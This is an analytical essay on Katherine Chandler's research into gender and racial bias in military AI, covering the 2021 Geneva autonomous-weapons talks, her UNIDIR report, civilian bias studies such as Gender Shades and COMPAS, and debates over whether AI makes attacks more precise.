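# Katherine Chandler on bias and the governance of military AI

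## The 2021 dispute over naming bias in the autonomous weapons talks

Katherine Chandler is a scholar of media and technology at Georgetown University who studies drones and military artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that ideas about who is a man, a woman, a civilian or a fighter enter military AI through its data, its design and its use. If she is right, the errors of these systems will affect some groups more than others, which undercuts the claim that AI makes war more precise.

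Chandler came to the subject from the history of drones. She holds a doctorate in rhetoric from the University of California, Berkeley, and her first book, *Unmanning* (2020), follows experimental pilotless aircraft in the United States from 1936 to 1992. According to Georgetown University's *Kate Chandler*, the book examines how people adjudicate life and death "as if control were 'unmanned'". Antipode's *Book Review Symposium* summarizes its history as running from aircraft that served as targets to systems that do the targeting. Many of the experiments failed. According to UBC Press' *Katherine Chandler*, a catalogue page for the book, she uses the crashes to show how much human action went into machines called unmanned.

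Chandler (2021), in *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, applied the same reasoning to AI. People fund, engineer, use, regulate and dispose of it, so nobody can separate the machine from human choices. She wrote the report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research institute within the UN, which published it in December 2021. She is now a fellow there and is building on the report, according to UNIDIR's *Katherine Chandler*. While she was working on the report, diplomats in Geneva were arguing over whether to mention gender and racial bias.

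### How the Geneva talks work

States have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties that restricts or bans weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. LAWS are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, though states have not agreed on a legal definition. Since 2017 the talks have been held in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group is open to all parties to the treaty and to other states, international organisations and campaign groups, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

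In 2019 the GGE agreed on eleven short, general Guiding Principles, which the parties to the treaty then endorsed. Under these principles, the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for using them, and states should assess and reduce risks while designing, developing, testing and deploying them. None of the principles includes bias, but the GGE's report of the same year listed possible bias in data sets among the issues that needed further consideration, as Digital Watch notes. So by 2021 every party, including those that would later object, had accepted bias as a fit subject for discussion.

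The GGE works by consensus, which means that a text can have wide support and still fail if a single state formally objects. Under its 2022 mandate, the group conducts its work and adopts its report by consensus (United Nations, 2022). Acheson (2021), in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 5*, called the practice "consensus-as-veto". Ray Acheson follows the talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, and is not a neutral observer, but the description of how the rule works is fair.

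### The disputed sentence

The GGE was supposed to produce results in 2021, as its mandate was running out and the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference would meet in December. It held three sessions that year, on 3–13 August, 24 September–1 October and 2–8 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, gathered proposals from many delegations into a paper of possible recommendations. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates the first version to 6 August.

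Acheson (2021) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 4* that part of the paper warned that the data sets behind an algorithm can "perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias", which affects whether a weapon complies with international law. The evidence for the technical claim and the legal claim is not equally good.

Thirteen states backed it in August: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Mexico, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, South Africa, Switzerland and Venezuela. So did the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. India, Russia and the United States opposed it. Australia, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom said that data bias might be a concern in some circumstances but needed more study, and that the Chair should change the text to reflect this.

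The supporters' legal concern was distinction, the rule that attackers must tell combatants from civilians and direct attacks only at combatants. Bruun's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, lists Austria and a cross-regional group of thirteen states among those who feared that targeting by algorithm would amplify social bias and so put distinction at risk. Acheson reported that Palestine's delegation also said a person killed by a biased system cannot seek justice, unlike someone harmed by one in civilian life, who may be able to.

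Acheson described the opposition as denialism, a way of stalling while weapons development continued. In Bruun's more measured account, the Russian and American delegations argued that it was premature to put bias into consensus recommendations but allowed that it could be an area of future work. India went further and argued that with correct programming, data sets can "remove any biases". This was a different and riskier argument because it conceded that there were biases to remove.

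States did not agree to the wording in 2021, because they agreed to none of the Chair's substantive recommendations. The Chair issued a revised paper on 20 September and an addendum on ethics on 29 September. The Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2021) called the revision a setback in important sections and too favourable to the weapons. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a campaign organisation, complained that the paper had far more on how to mitigate risks than on whether there were any, and saw no way for states to reach consensus on it. The GGE closed in December without agreed conclusions, and its report included a summary by the Chair as an annex. The Review Conference then extended the talks into 2022, as reported in Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*.

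An episode at that conference suggests how easily wording can be held up. Panama proposed what would have been the first reference to gender in a CCW outcome document, a paragraph on the perspectives of women, men, boys and girls and on women's part in decisions. Russia offered a weaker version about balanced involvement in meetings, and Panama accepted it. A few hours later, according to Acheson (2021), in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 11*, Russia called the whole paragraph superfluous and asked for its deletion. Ireland asked whether Russia was now objecting to its own proposal, which it was. The paragraph concerned who takes part in the talks, not what is in the data, so the episode is weak evidence about why Russia opposed the bias sentence.

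### Chandler's argument

Chandler joined the dispute shortly before the session that opened on 24 September, with *AI is Often Biased*, an article in The Global Observatory. She was then an assistant professor at Georgetown and a consultant to UNIDIR. Her target was the objection that states needed further research to assess whether AI systems are biased or not. She found it surprising. The argument runs roughly as follows:

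1. Civilian AI systems show gender and racial bias, and they do so repeatedly, in fields as far apart as criminal justice, translation and job advertising.
2. The bias has identifiable causes. Systems trained on data reproduce the inequalities in the data, and data sets that skew toward white men leave the systems worse at recognising everyone else.
3. Military AI draws on the same methods, so it is open to the same faults.
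4. Missing military evidence is therefore no reason to leave the risk out.

The argument depends most on its third step, which Chandler mostly took for granted in the article, saying only that one can extrapolate from existing models. Three months later, she stated explicitly that machine learning for military purposes draws on existing civilian models and data. She acknowledged in both the article and the report that less research exists on military applications.

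She offers imagined cases in place of military studies. In some of the less dramatic ones, a translation program used by military intelligence renders a person of unspecified gender as a man, a recruitment algorithm passes over qualified women because few women served in the past, and a voice control system fails to recognise a female pilot.

In The Global Observatory, Chandler gives more serious examples involving weapons. She writes that the criteria for who counts as a combatant will probably involve gender, age, race and ability, and that assumptions about men's roles may lead a system to class civilian men as fighters. The system might fail to recognise a woman of colour near a military fortification as human. It might also mistake a group of people with partly covered faces, including women and children, for men of military age. She asks for a gender audit of military AI and ends by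 warning diplomats against turning "a gender-blind eye" to the consequences while they wait for research.

### How far the inference carries

The draft sentence said that data sets *can* perpetuate or amplify bias. Supporting that claim takes a mechanism and some cases where it has operated, and Chandler provides both. A model learns from examples in the same way when the customer is a military. The American delegation could also have found some of the information it wanted about skewed data in its own Defense Department. In 2020 Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the data behind current AI systems did not represent the world's terrain, or even its faces. Chandler quotes him in the December report.

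So the extrapolation shows that the risk is real enough to look for, but not how large it is. One review that Chandler cites found gender bias in 44 per cent of 133 systems, but she describes all 133 as biased, so the figure does not show how common bias is in AI generally, let alone in weapons. She also points out that battlefields are harsher and more variable than any sample of data that developers will have. This makes errors more likely and makes error rates from civilian tests a poor guide to errors in battle.

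Civilian findings also cannot settle who gets hurt, because that depends on what the weapon does with the system's output. Suppose a system fails to recognise a woman as a person. If the weapon fires only at people it has identified as fighters, the failure may protect her. If it fires at a fortification after checking for people nearby, the same failure removes a reason to hold fire, and she dies. Chandler's example is of the second kind. A civilian man faces the opposite problem if the system mistakes him for a fighter. A weapon that attacks only radars or missiles may not classify people at all, in which case studies of face recognition are of little relevance. In the same talks, the ICRC proposed limiting autonomous weapons to military objects, but states could not agree on that either.

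The US delegation argued, in Bruun's account, that autonomous weapons could in some instances improve on existing ethical standards, partly through greater accuracy. This argument compares machines with soldiers, who are biased too, as well as frightened and tired, so evidence that machines are biased does not refute it. Chandler replies that models can amplify human prejudice as well as copy it, and there are civilian cases of this. But only tests comparing a given weapon with the troops it would replace could show whether it would do worse.

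The objecting states could make three good arguments without claiming that AI is free of bias. First, agreed language tends to become the starting point for the next text, so a premature sentence is hard to take back. That December, India, Turkey and the United States wanted any political declaration to rest on past consensus. Second, the 2019 report had already set bias down for further consideration, and the states could say they were content to go on considering it. Third, they could ask what the word meant. Chandler distinguishes a statistician's bias, where a sample differs from the population, from a lawyer's, which is judgement based on prejudice, and from her own, the ways in which one gender is privileged over others. Three years later, in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) were still proposing an account of bias that policymakers might come to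 share.

Opponents could also note that the supporters overclaimed. Brazil, Chile and Mexico spoke of risks "proven without a doubt", but that was not true for weapons. An earlier report on the same subject, UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, had likewise pointed to non-military cases such as loan processing, teacher evaluation and policing.

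India's argument is weaker. Better data does help, and Chandler cites a later evaluation of commercial face classifiers that found lower error rates than an earlier one, although error rates still tended to be highest for dark-skinned women. But by Chandler's definition, a data set can match the population exactly and still carry gender bias, because the population is itself unequal. A programmer who wants to remove that bias has to decide what the system should do instead, and cannot make that decision just by programming correctly. In *Falling under the radar*, Bode (2024) similarly told the GGE's delegates that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one.

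The need for "more research" was therefore a decent reason to soften the second half of the Chair's sentence, which concerned law, but a poor reason to strike the first half. The seven hedging states came close to saying this. The evidence available in 2021 would have supported a text saying that data sets can carry social bias and that this may affect legal compliance where a weapon classifies people.

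Palestine's delegation asked those who wanted further studies whether they would also accept a moratorium on developing the weapons until the studies were finished. It is unclear whether Russia or the United States would have accepted one. The question was a good one because the militaries building such systems are also best placed to test them and publish the results. UNIDIR (2024) reported that there was still less research on military AI than on civilian AI.

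## The December 2021 report: how gender norms enter a military AI system

With so little military evidence to draw on, Chandler devoted much of her December report to how gender norms could enter an AI system. Gender norms are the roles, behaviours and attributes that a society at a given time considers appropriate for women, men, girls, boys and others. She says they can enter at every stage of the machine learning life cycle, which runs from data collection through training, testing and use to disposal. She reproduces a diagram of this cycle by the researchers Suresh and Guttag. The diagram is a loop, because decisions that people make with a model's help change the world from which they collect the next data.

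### What counts as gender bias

Chandler defines gender bias as any way of privileging one gender over others, so her definition can apply even to data with no statistical bias. An army might train a recruitment model on complete and accurate records of everyone it has promoted in thirty years. These records cover the whole population, so they have no statistical bias. But if the army rarely promoted women, the model will tend to rank women low, which is gender bias by Chandler's definition.

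The definition is less useful for deciding when treating the genders differently is wrong. A relief programme that sends some supplies only to women treats the genders differently, and Chandler wants relief systems to do that. Her glossary adds that bias is "usually in a way considered to be unfair", without specifying who judges what is unfair.

The same definition covers bias against men. One of Chandler's examples is a system that mistakes a civilian man for a fighter. Another, from peacetime, is a smile-detection program that wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than other groups. She acknowledges that accounting for non-binary people poses significant problems for AI that her report mostly leaves aside.

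### Builders, data and labels

Chandler begins with the people who build the systems. According to figures she cites, women made up 24 per cent of the world's computer scientists and wrote 12 per cent of publications on machine learning. In 2019 they held 25 per cent of jobs in the US defence industry and 22 per cent of senior posts. Builders decide what to measure and what counts as a good result, so an assumption they all share may go unnoticed.

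That is plausible, but headcounts do not prove it. A mixed team can train a model on the same skewed data as an all-male one, and Chandler does not compare the two. She does say hiring more women engineers would not be enough, and she wants scholars of gender and identity involved as well.

Much of the data comes from the Internet, which about 40 per cent of people could not use in 2021, most of them women and girls. The choice of data matters as well as the quantity. Google Translate improved when developers used the bilingual records of the Canadian Parliament, which were already well translated. Pieceworkers, many of them in the Global South, do much of the work of sorting the data into fixed categories. Using categories such as "male" and "female" means deciding how to divide people before the model has learned anything.

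Speech recognition is one of Chandler's main examples, but she gets a number wrong. She writes that a 2016 study found a program 70 per cent more likely to recognise men's speech accurately than women's. The paper she cites, linguist Rachael Tatman's *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (2017), contains no such figure. Tatman checked automatic captions for 80 people, eight men and eight women from each of five regions, reading a list of single words. The test was hard because the software had no surrounding sentence to provide context and people pronounce the listed words in different ways. The software made more errors on women's speech than on men's.

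The 70 per cent figure comes from Tatman's earlier account of the work, which Larson quotes in *Research shows gender bias in Google's voice recognition*. A man chosen at random from the sample has an almost 70 per cent chance of having more accurate captions than a woman chosen at random. With no gap between the groups, the chance would be 50 per cent. Tatman started from Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the distance between two averages, which was 0.7. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the chance is Φ(0.7/√2), or about 0.69, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

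The Eticas Foundation gives the underlying rates as 47 per cent of words correct for women and 60 per cent for men. A man's word was therefore about 28 per cent more likely to come out right, which is still a large gap. Chandler's misreading had already appeared, in the same wording, in a blog post, *You've gone ultrasonic again* (2019).

The finding was also less certain than it appears in the report. Google objected that the sample was small and said its own recogniser had made 10 per cent fewer word errors on female speakers. Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, found no reliable gender difference in either Microsoft's system or YouTube's. They did find that YouTube's captions were less accurate for speakers who were not white.

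Tests from 2026 had mixed results. Most of the models in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026) recognised men's speech better than women's, by 17.1 points in the worst case, though one did slightly better on women's. *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (2026) found no significant overall gap between men and women, and *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found only limited evidence of one.

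In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), the gender gap in speech recognition errors depended on the data set. The gap was negligible on one collection of recordings, but on another, Fair-Speech, the newest generation of models had error rates 1.5 to 2.4 times as high for men as for women. The Fair-Speech data may explain this gap more than men's speech does, since *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that comparable studies find no gap that large.

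Chandler's general statement that voice recognition works better for men was therefore too strong, and still is. Gaps by race and accent are better documented. In a 2020 study that *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) summarises, five commercial systems got 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Later models still do better with native speakers than with non-native speakers, and with North American accents than with British or Australian ones.

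### What training adds

Training turns the data into a set of statistical associations. Chandler gives the example of a model trained on Google News articles that connected "computer scientist" with "man" more strongly than the articles did. This is her best evidence that a system can amplify a prejudice as well as copy it. Translation programs have similarly supplied "he said" when the original language did not specify a gender.

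Leaving gender out of the data does not prevent this, because other facts can stand in for it. In the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR), Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi describe Gild, a hiring platform that ranked programmers partly by how much time they spent sharing code online. Women do more unpaid care, which leaves them less time to share code, and some use male identities online to avoid harassment. Smith and Rustagi say the platform therefore ranked women lower.

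A different fault arises when developers fit one model to everybody. The model works best for the largest group and worse for a smaller group whose speech or behaviour follows another pattern, even if all the data about that group is correct. Chandler's example is language-processing software used on a dialect.

### Errors that an average conceals

Developers could catch much of this in testing, but only if they measure errors separately for each group. For example, a hypothetical system might have an error rate of 1 per cent for 90 per cent of people and 35 per cent for the other 10 per cent. Its overall error rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 35% = 4.4%, so it would meet a buyer's requirement of 95 per cent accuracy despite failing one group more than a third of the time. If that group made up only 2 per cent of the test set, the measured error rate would fall to about 1.7 per cent.

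The invented error rates are close to real ones. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. IBM's overall error rate of 12.1 per cent obscured the fact that its program misclassified about one in three darker-skinned women.

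The errors of the Face++ program are the clearest case for what Chandler calls an intersectional analysis, which looks at how gender combines with race, age, ability and other categories, because looking at each category separately can miss harm to people who belong to more than one. The program was wrong about 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women but only 0.7 per cent of darker-skinned men, the lowest rate of any group. The overall error rates of 21.3 per cent for women and 16.5 per cent for darker-skinned people don't show this gap.

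The test covered only gender classification, which is narrower than the facial recognition Chandler describes. The programs had to guess whether a face was male or female, and did not try to identify anyone. They could give only those two answers, so Buolamwini and Gebru had to sort the politicians the same way, by name, title and appearance. The two researchers suspected that skin colour was not the whole cause, and that the programs might have learned from too few examples of how darker-skinned women present themselves as women. If so, a gender norm entered the programs in the way Chandler describes.

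*Actionable Auditing* reports that by August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, and errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did less well. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* gives their error rates for darker-skinned women as 31 per cent and 22.5 per cent respectively. Publicity seems to have helped, at least with the companies that received it. These figures are not a guide to the face systems that a military could buy in 2026.

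*Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) tests speech models that use a picture of the speaker as well as the sound. For one model and Indian-accented speech, changing the still face shifted the error rate by 0.36 points between genders, 3.22 between ethnic groups and 4.81 between combinations of the two. Some of that increase is arithmetic, since splitting people into finer groups can only widen the gap between the best and worst error rates.

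Finer groups are also smaller. Two genders, six skin types and five age bands already make 60 combinations, and a tester needs enough people in each. Chandler does not say how a military should choose which combinations to test.

### COMPAS and the choice of which error to count

A system can also do harm through the way people use it. Chandler's main example of bias in official decisions is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants in American courts are to reoffend. She writes that it was twice as likely to put Black people in the high-risk category. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports more specifically that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be misclassified as higher risk.

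ProPublica's journalists compared defendants' risk scores in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years, counting a new arrest as reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk. By ProPublica's counts, the program rated 59 per cent of all Black defendants and 35 per cent of all white defendants as medium or high risk. That is a ratio of 1.7, so "twice as likely" is right only for people who did not reoffend.

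In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the vendor Northpointe, whose product equivant now owns, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe argued that a given rating meant much the same for everyone. ProPublica's figures support this, since 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants with higher scores reoffended. ProPublica replied that the wrong predictions still fell unequally on Black and white defendants.

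Both were right about the numbers. Call the share of a group that reoffends *r*. Call the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct the precision, and the share of reoffenders whom the program rated higher risk the hit rate. Then, for any group:

false alarm rate = hit rate × (1 − precision) / precision × *r* / (1 − *r*)

In the Broward data, *r* was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With precision roughly equal, the group with the higher *r* must suffer more false alarms unless the program catches a smaller share of that group's reoffenders, and it caught a larger share of Black reoffenders. Careful programming can't avoid this, so someone has to decide which inequality matters more. And *r* counts arrests, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the inequality is in the data before the program runs.

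Chandler also accurately reports a less familiar result, that COMPAS made women look more dangerous than they were. Among people rated high-risk, 47.5 per cent of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a later re-analysis, found the same pattern at every level of predicted risk. Northpointe sold a separate test for women that could have reduced this error, but Broward County chose not to use it.

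This supports Chandler's claim that bias can enter during use, after the model is finished. She adds that operators may bring their own assumptions to a result, or trust the software too much to question it. The ProPublica figures are weaker evidence for her claim that such models amplify inequality, because the journalists compared scores with later arrests, not with the decisions judges would have made without the scores.

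### Disposal and global inequality

The report gives the least evidence about disposal. Chandler worries that data last longer than the purpose for which people gave them. She had already warned in The Global Observatory that someone might turn information from wartime relief into a weapon. In the report she says the same of ordinary photographs on the Internet, but she cites no case of either.

The risk is greater for people whose governments do not control the data about them. Africa and Latin America together had less than 5 per cent of all shared data centres, while the United States, Europe and China had 85 per cent of the world's fastest computers. Chandler infers that a few countries will build most military AI, and that their ideas about gender roles and what a threat looks like will go into products that others use. She adds that language tools are so expensive to train that thousands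 of languages may never have them.

Her argument is in some tension with itself here. The obvious remedy for a system that works badly for people missing from its data is to collect more data about them, but Chandler also writes that, for many people, inclusion will end in technologies built to "surveil, criminalize and control them". A face recognition system that cannot recognise a woman serves her poorly at an airport, but the same failure gives her some protection at a demonstration. Chandler leaves open the question of when accuracy is worth having.

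### How much of this has happened

Chandler's broadest statistic comes from a review of 133 biased systems, 34 of which showed both gender and racial bias. SSIR published the count, which was made by people who had helped compile the list it came from, the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership's *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. The list contains only documented examples of bias, so it excludes any AI system that treats everyone alike, and its compilers invited readers to send in more examples. The 44 per cent with gender bias therefore depends on which failures journalists and researchers looked for.

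Chandler words this correctly, but others do not, as in Donzel's (2026) headline, *44% of AIs contain gender bias*. The list does show that the failures occur in many fields, including hiring, credit, health care and cars, which makes it hard to dismiss them as the fault of one careless company.

Chandler offers none of the 133 as a military example. The four military cases that she imagines outside weapons differ in how much civilian evidence stands behind them:

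- **Translation** has the most direct support. Civilian programs have repeatedly turned people of unstated gender into men.
- **Recruitment** has good support by analogy. Social media platforms have shown better-paid job advertisements to men more often than to women.
- **Voice control** that fails a female pilot is possible, but the speech tests do not show that women generally fare worse. The maker would have to test the actual system, with the aircraft's noise and the pilots' accents.
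- **Relief** that leaves out what women and girls need has no documented civilian counterpart in the report. It would not take a sophisticated fault, only a planner who forgot to put those needs on the list.

Chandler cites a survey of 250 defence technology leaders from forces allied to NATO, in which 49 per cent said they had already tested AI in some part of their work. The survey does not give error rates for women, men or any other group.

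## Why she doubts that AI makes attacks more precise

Militaries call an attack precise when the weapon lands where they aimed it, whether or not they should have aimed there. The claim that AI makes attacks more precise can mean either that weapons will hit their targets more often or that the people they hit will more often be lawful targets. Chandler doubts the claim about lawful targets and doesn't argue that guided weapons miss.

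Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, illustrate the difference with a Swiss watch that keeps time to fractions of a second but is set three hours behind. Guided munitions made up 8 per cent of American fire in the 1991 Gulf War, 29 per cent of NATO's in Kosovo and 68 per cent in the Iraq War of 2003. Yet precision strikes in Iraq failed to kill the senior leaders they targeted and killed over 100 civilian bystanders.

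### Chandler and Suchman on precision

Chandler has said little about precision directly. In the December report, she disputes that machine models are neutral and that they will identify people correctly. In a March 2022 summary of the report, she questions whether technologies can be more objective than people and worries that machines would turn changeable social norms into fixed rules, with lethal consequences.

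A month earlier, on the podcast The Good Robot, she raised a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. She said military AI is an attempt to turn "subjects into targets", and asked what it would look like if people built it to prevent violence and to establish who should not be a target. She may return to the subject during her current fellowship at UNIDIR, which deals with how technical systems interact with international law and norms on the use of force.

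Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology at Lancaster University whom Chandler thanks for comments on her report, makes the fuller argument about precision. She disputed American claims of precision in 2020 in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025), she separates a weapon's accuracy in reaching its target from the validity of choosing that target, a distinction she credits to Grégoire Chamayou's book *A Theory of the Drone*. She argues that improving accuracy does not address doubts about validity.

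One of her examples is Project Maven, which the Pentagon announced in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. People labelled 150,000 images for it by hand, using 38 categories that included "ISIS pickup truck". A camera can show a pickup truck but not that it belongs to ISIS. Somebody made that judgement before the training began, and the model will reproduce it. Chandler makes the same kind of argument about gender.

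### Pictures, balloons and a war's records

Her first case is ImageNet, a public collection of more than 14 million images from the Internet, which researchers have used to train and test image models. In one study of the collection, over half the images came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and less than 3 per cent came from China and India. Tools trained on ImageNet labelled a white woman in a white wedding dress as a bride, but a North Indian woman in a wedding sari as performance art. This matters for weapons because clothing is one of the few clues to a stranger's identity that a camera can pick up.

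In 2019 researchers introduced a harder test, ObjectNet. They paid freelancers to photograph objects tipped on their sides, at odd angles and in cluttered rooms. Image models' accuracy fell from 97 per cent on ImageNet to between 50 and 55 per cent on ObjectNet. These scores are out of date, because the models have improved greatly since then. The test also used objects rather than people, so the fall is evidence of fragility, not gender bias. It does support Chandler's narrower point that a model can score well on familiar pictures but badly on unfamiliar ones, which are common on battlefields.

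Chandler next describes an exercise in which military cadets trained miniature robotic tanks, each armed with a spear, to attack balloons. Red balloons represented enemy fighters, and other colours represented civilians. Some cadets taught their tanks to turn away from civilians, while others trained theirs more aggressively, and those tanks burst civilian balloons freely.

The exercise shows how much depends on the people who program a weapon, but the exercise's designers had already solved the hardest problem, identifying the enemy, by colouring the enemy red. Chandler asks what data could identify fighters in a war where they don't reliably wear uniforms. If the model can't tell fighters from civilians, she argues, it doesn't matter that its user chose to protect civilians. This is slightly overstated, because a careful user could set the weapon to hold fire whenever the model's confidence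 is low, although that wouldn't help when the model makes a mistake with high confidence.

Chandler considers what would happen if a model were trained on records of the war in Afghanistan. Soldiers there judged whether someone was an acceptable target partly by gender and age, so the model would probably learn that men of military age are potential targets and that women and children are not. This would turn a judgement that soldiers made in particular circumstances into a rule that also covered civilian men. The model might also rely on Afghan dress and head coverings, which would cause errors elsewhere. Even if gender were left out of the data, uniforms or signs of weapons could serve as proxies for it.

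This example is hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on how developers label the data. If they label people according to how soldiers treated them, a civilian whom soldiers mistook for a fighter and killed is labeled a fighter, and the model learns the mistake as a correct answer. If investigators had established afterwards who each person was, the model could learn from the mistake instead.

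American records from the air war against ISIS would be poor material for that. Suchman describes how the journalist Azmat Khan and her team analysed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths. They found that the military had failed to detect civilians, to investigate on the ground and to identify causes.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Chandler discusses one case of a possibly autonomous weapon in combat. A UN panel of experts reported that on 27 March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government may have used drones with autonomous target recognition to hunt down retreating opponents and their supply convoys. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small drone that explodes close to a person, under remote control or autonomously. It is unclear whether an operator was in control.

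There is also no public information about the drone's machine learning model. A promotional video shows the drone attacking a square, stationary target, which Chandler rightly says is nothing like following a fighter's face in a war.

Libya is weak evidence for her wider argument, as she partly concedes. She reports no sign that the drone broke the rules of engagement, and retreating fighters can be lawful targets. The panel attributed civilian casualties in the first half of 2020 mainly to ground fighting and explosive remnants of war. Nothing in the case shows an error about gender. The case does show that when no outsider knows how a weapon picked its target, its users can exploit the uncertainty to deflect criticism. The same uncertainty would make it hard for them to prove that the weapon worked well.

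### Who would be misidentified

Chandler expects AI to mistake some people for targets and to overlook others. She wrote in The Global Observatory that face recognition could make civilian men "hyper-visible as targets". In the report, she adds that a program that over-identifies men as combatants may miss women soldiers. In her example of the woman of colour near a fortification, the system does not detect the woman at all.

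These errors have different consequences under the law of war. Mistaking a civilian man for a fighter directly undermines the required distinction between civilians and fighters. Missing a woman who is a fighter deprives the attacker of a lawful target and puts the attacker's own troops at risk. The law also requires commanders to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Failing to recognise a woman as a person can distort that judgement, because a commander can't weigh the death of someone the system didn't count.

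An enemy could exploit an AI system's predictable errors. Chandler suggests that armies might adapt camouflage so that AI mistakes soldiers for civilians, and could use gender to do it. If a system reliably passes over women, an armed group has a reason to send women or to dress men as women. Troops who discover this may then distrust every woman they meet, which could put women in danger.

### Accurate strikes on the wrong people

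A worked example, which is not Chandler's, shows how little accurate weapons help when identification is poor. Suppose 1,000 men live in a district and 50 of them are fighters. A classifier correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the civilians:

- Fighters flagged: 0.9 × 50 = 45
- Civilians flagged: 0.1 × 950 = 95
- Civilians as a share of all men flagged: 95 / 140, or 68 per cent

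If an army attacks everyone on the list and every weapon hits its target, about two in three of the men it hits will be civilians. The classifier is right about 900 of the 1,000 men, so its maker could truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy. But civilians outnumber fighters by 19 to one, so the small share of civilians it wrongly lists amounts to more men than the large share of fighters it correctly lists.

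The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of civilians, they would make up about 17 per cent of the list. If half the men were fighters and the original error rates held, civilians would make up 10 per cent. The same system could therefore perform acceptably against an armed column and terribly in a town.

The example also doesn't show whether soldiers would do better than the classifier. If soldiers picked out 80 per cent of the fighters and wrongly suspected 20 per cent of the civilians, they would list 40 fighters and 190 civilians, so 83 per cent of the people on their list would be civilians. Even this bad classifier would be an improvement on those soldiers.

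### The case that AI reduces civilian harm

Supporters of AI in weapons can point to how inaccurate bombing used to be. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that militaries have used weapons with considerable autonomy since the 1980s, and that these are far better than the area bombing of the Second World War. Destroying one compound then would have taken a couple of dozen aircraft and tens of thousands of pounds of bombs.

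Cheap electronics have extended this to small drones. Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the “Democratization of Warfare”* describes a Ukrainian module, costing $150 to $620, that keeps a drone on course for its target after its operator loses contact. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* credits Ukraine with hit rates above 80 per cent using low-cost precision systems. Chandler gives this benefit little attention, though a bomb that misses a fighter and hits the house next door can kill civilians, as a mistaken identification can.

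Her opponents also argue that AI could identify targets more accurately. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary who launched Project Maven, said in 2021 that misidentified targets were the biggest contributor to inadvertent attacks. He argued that people make such mistakes all the time in battle, so there is a moral imperative to pursue the hypothesis that AI would make fewer. Suchman quotes him to disagree, and calls the hypothesis a leap of faith. But Work agrees with Suchman and Chandler that the problem lies in identification, and he said the hypothesis was still to be proven.

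*Because We Take Our Values to War* goes further, stating that in certain scenarios some AI systems can distinguish military from civilian targets more effectively than humans. Horowitz's example is a weapon trained to recognise Russian tanks. Civilians don't drive tanks, so recognising one nearly settles whether it is a lawful target. Chandler worries about the case of a man in ordinary clothes, where nothing comparable settles whether he is a fighter. Horowitz is also right that a system seems like a better weapon if it hits a specific target more reliably than an 18-year-old on his fifth cigarette, but somebody still has to specify the target.

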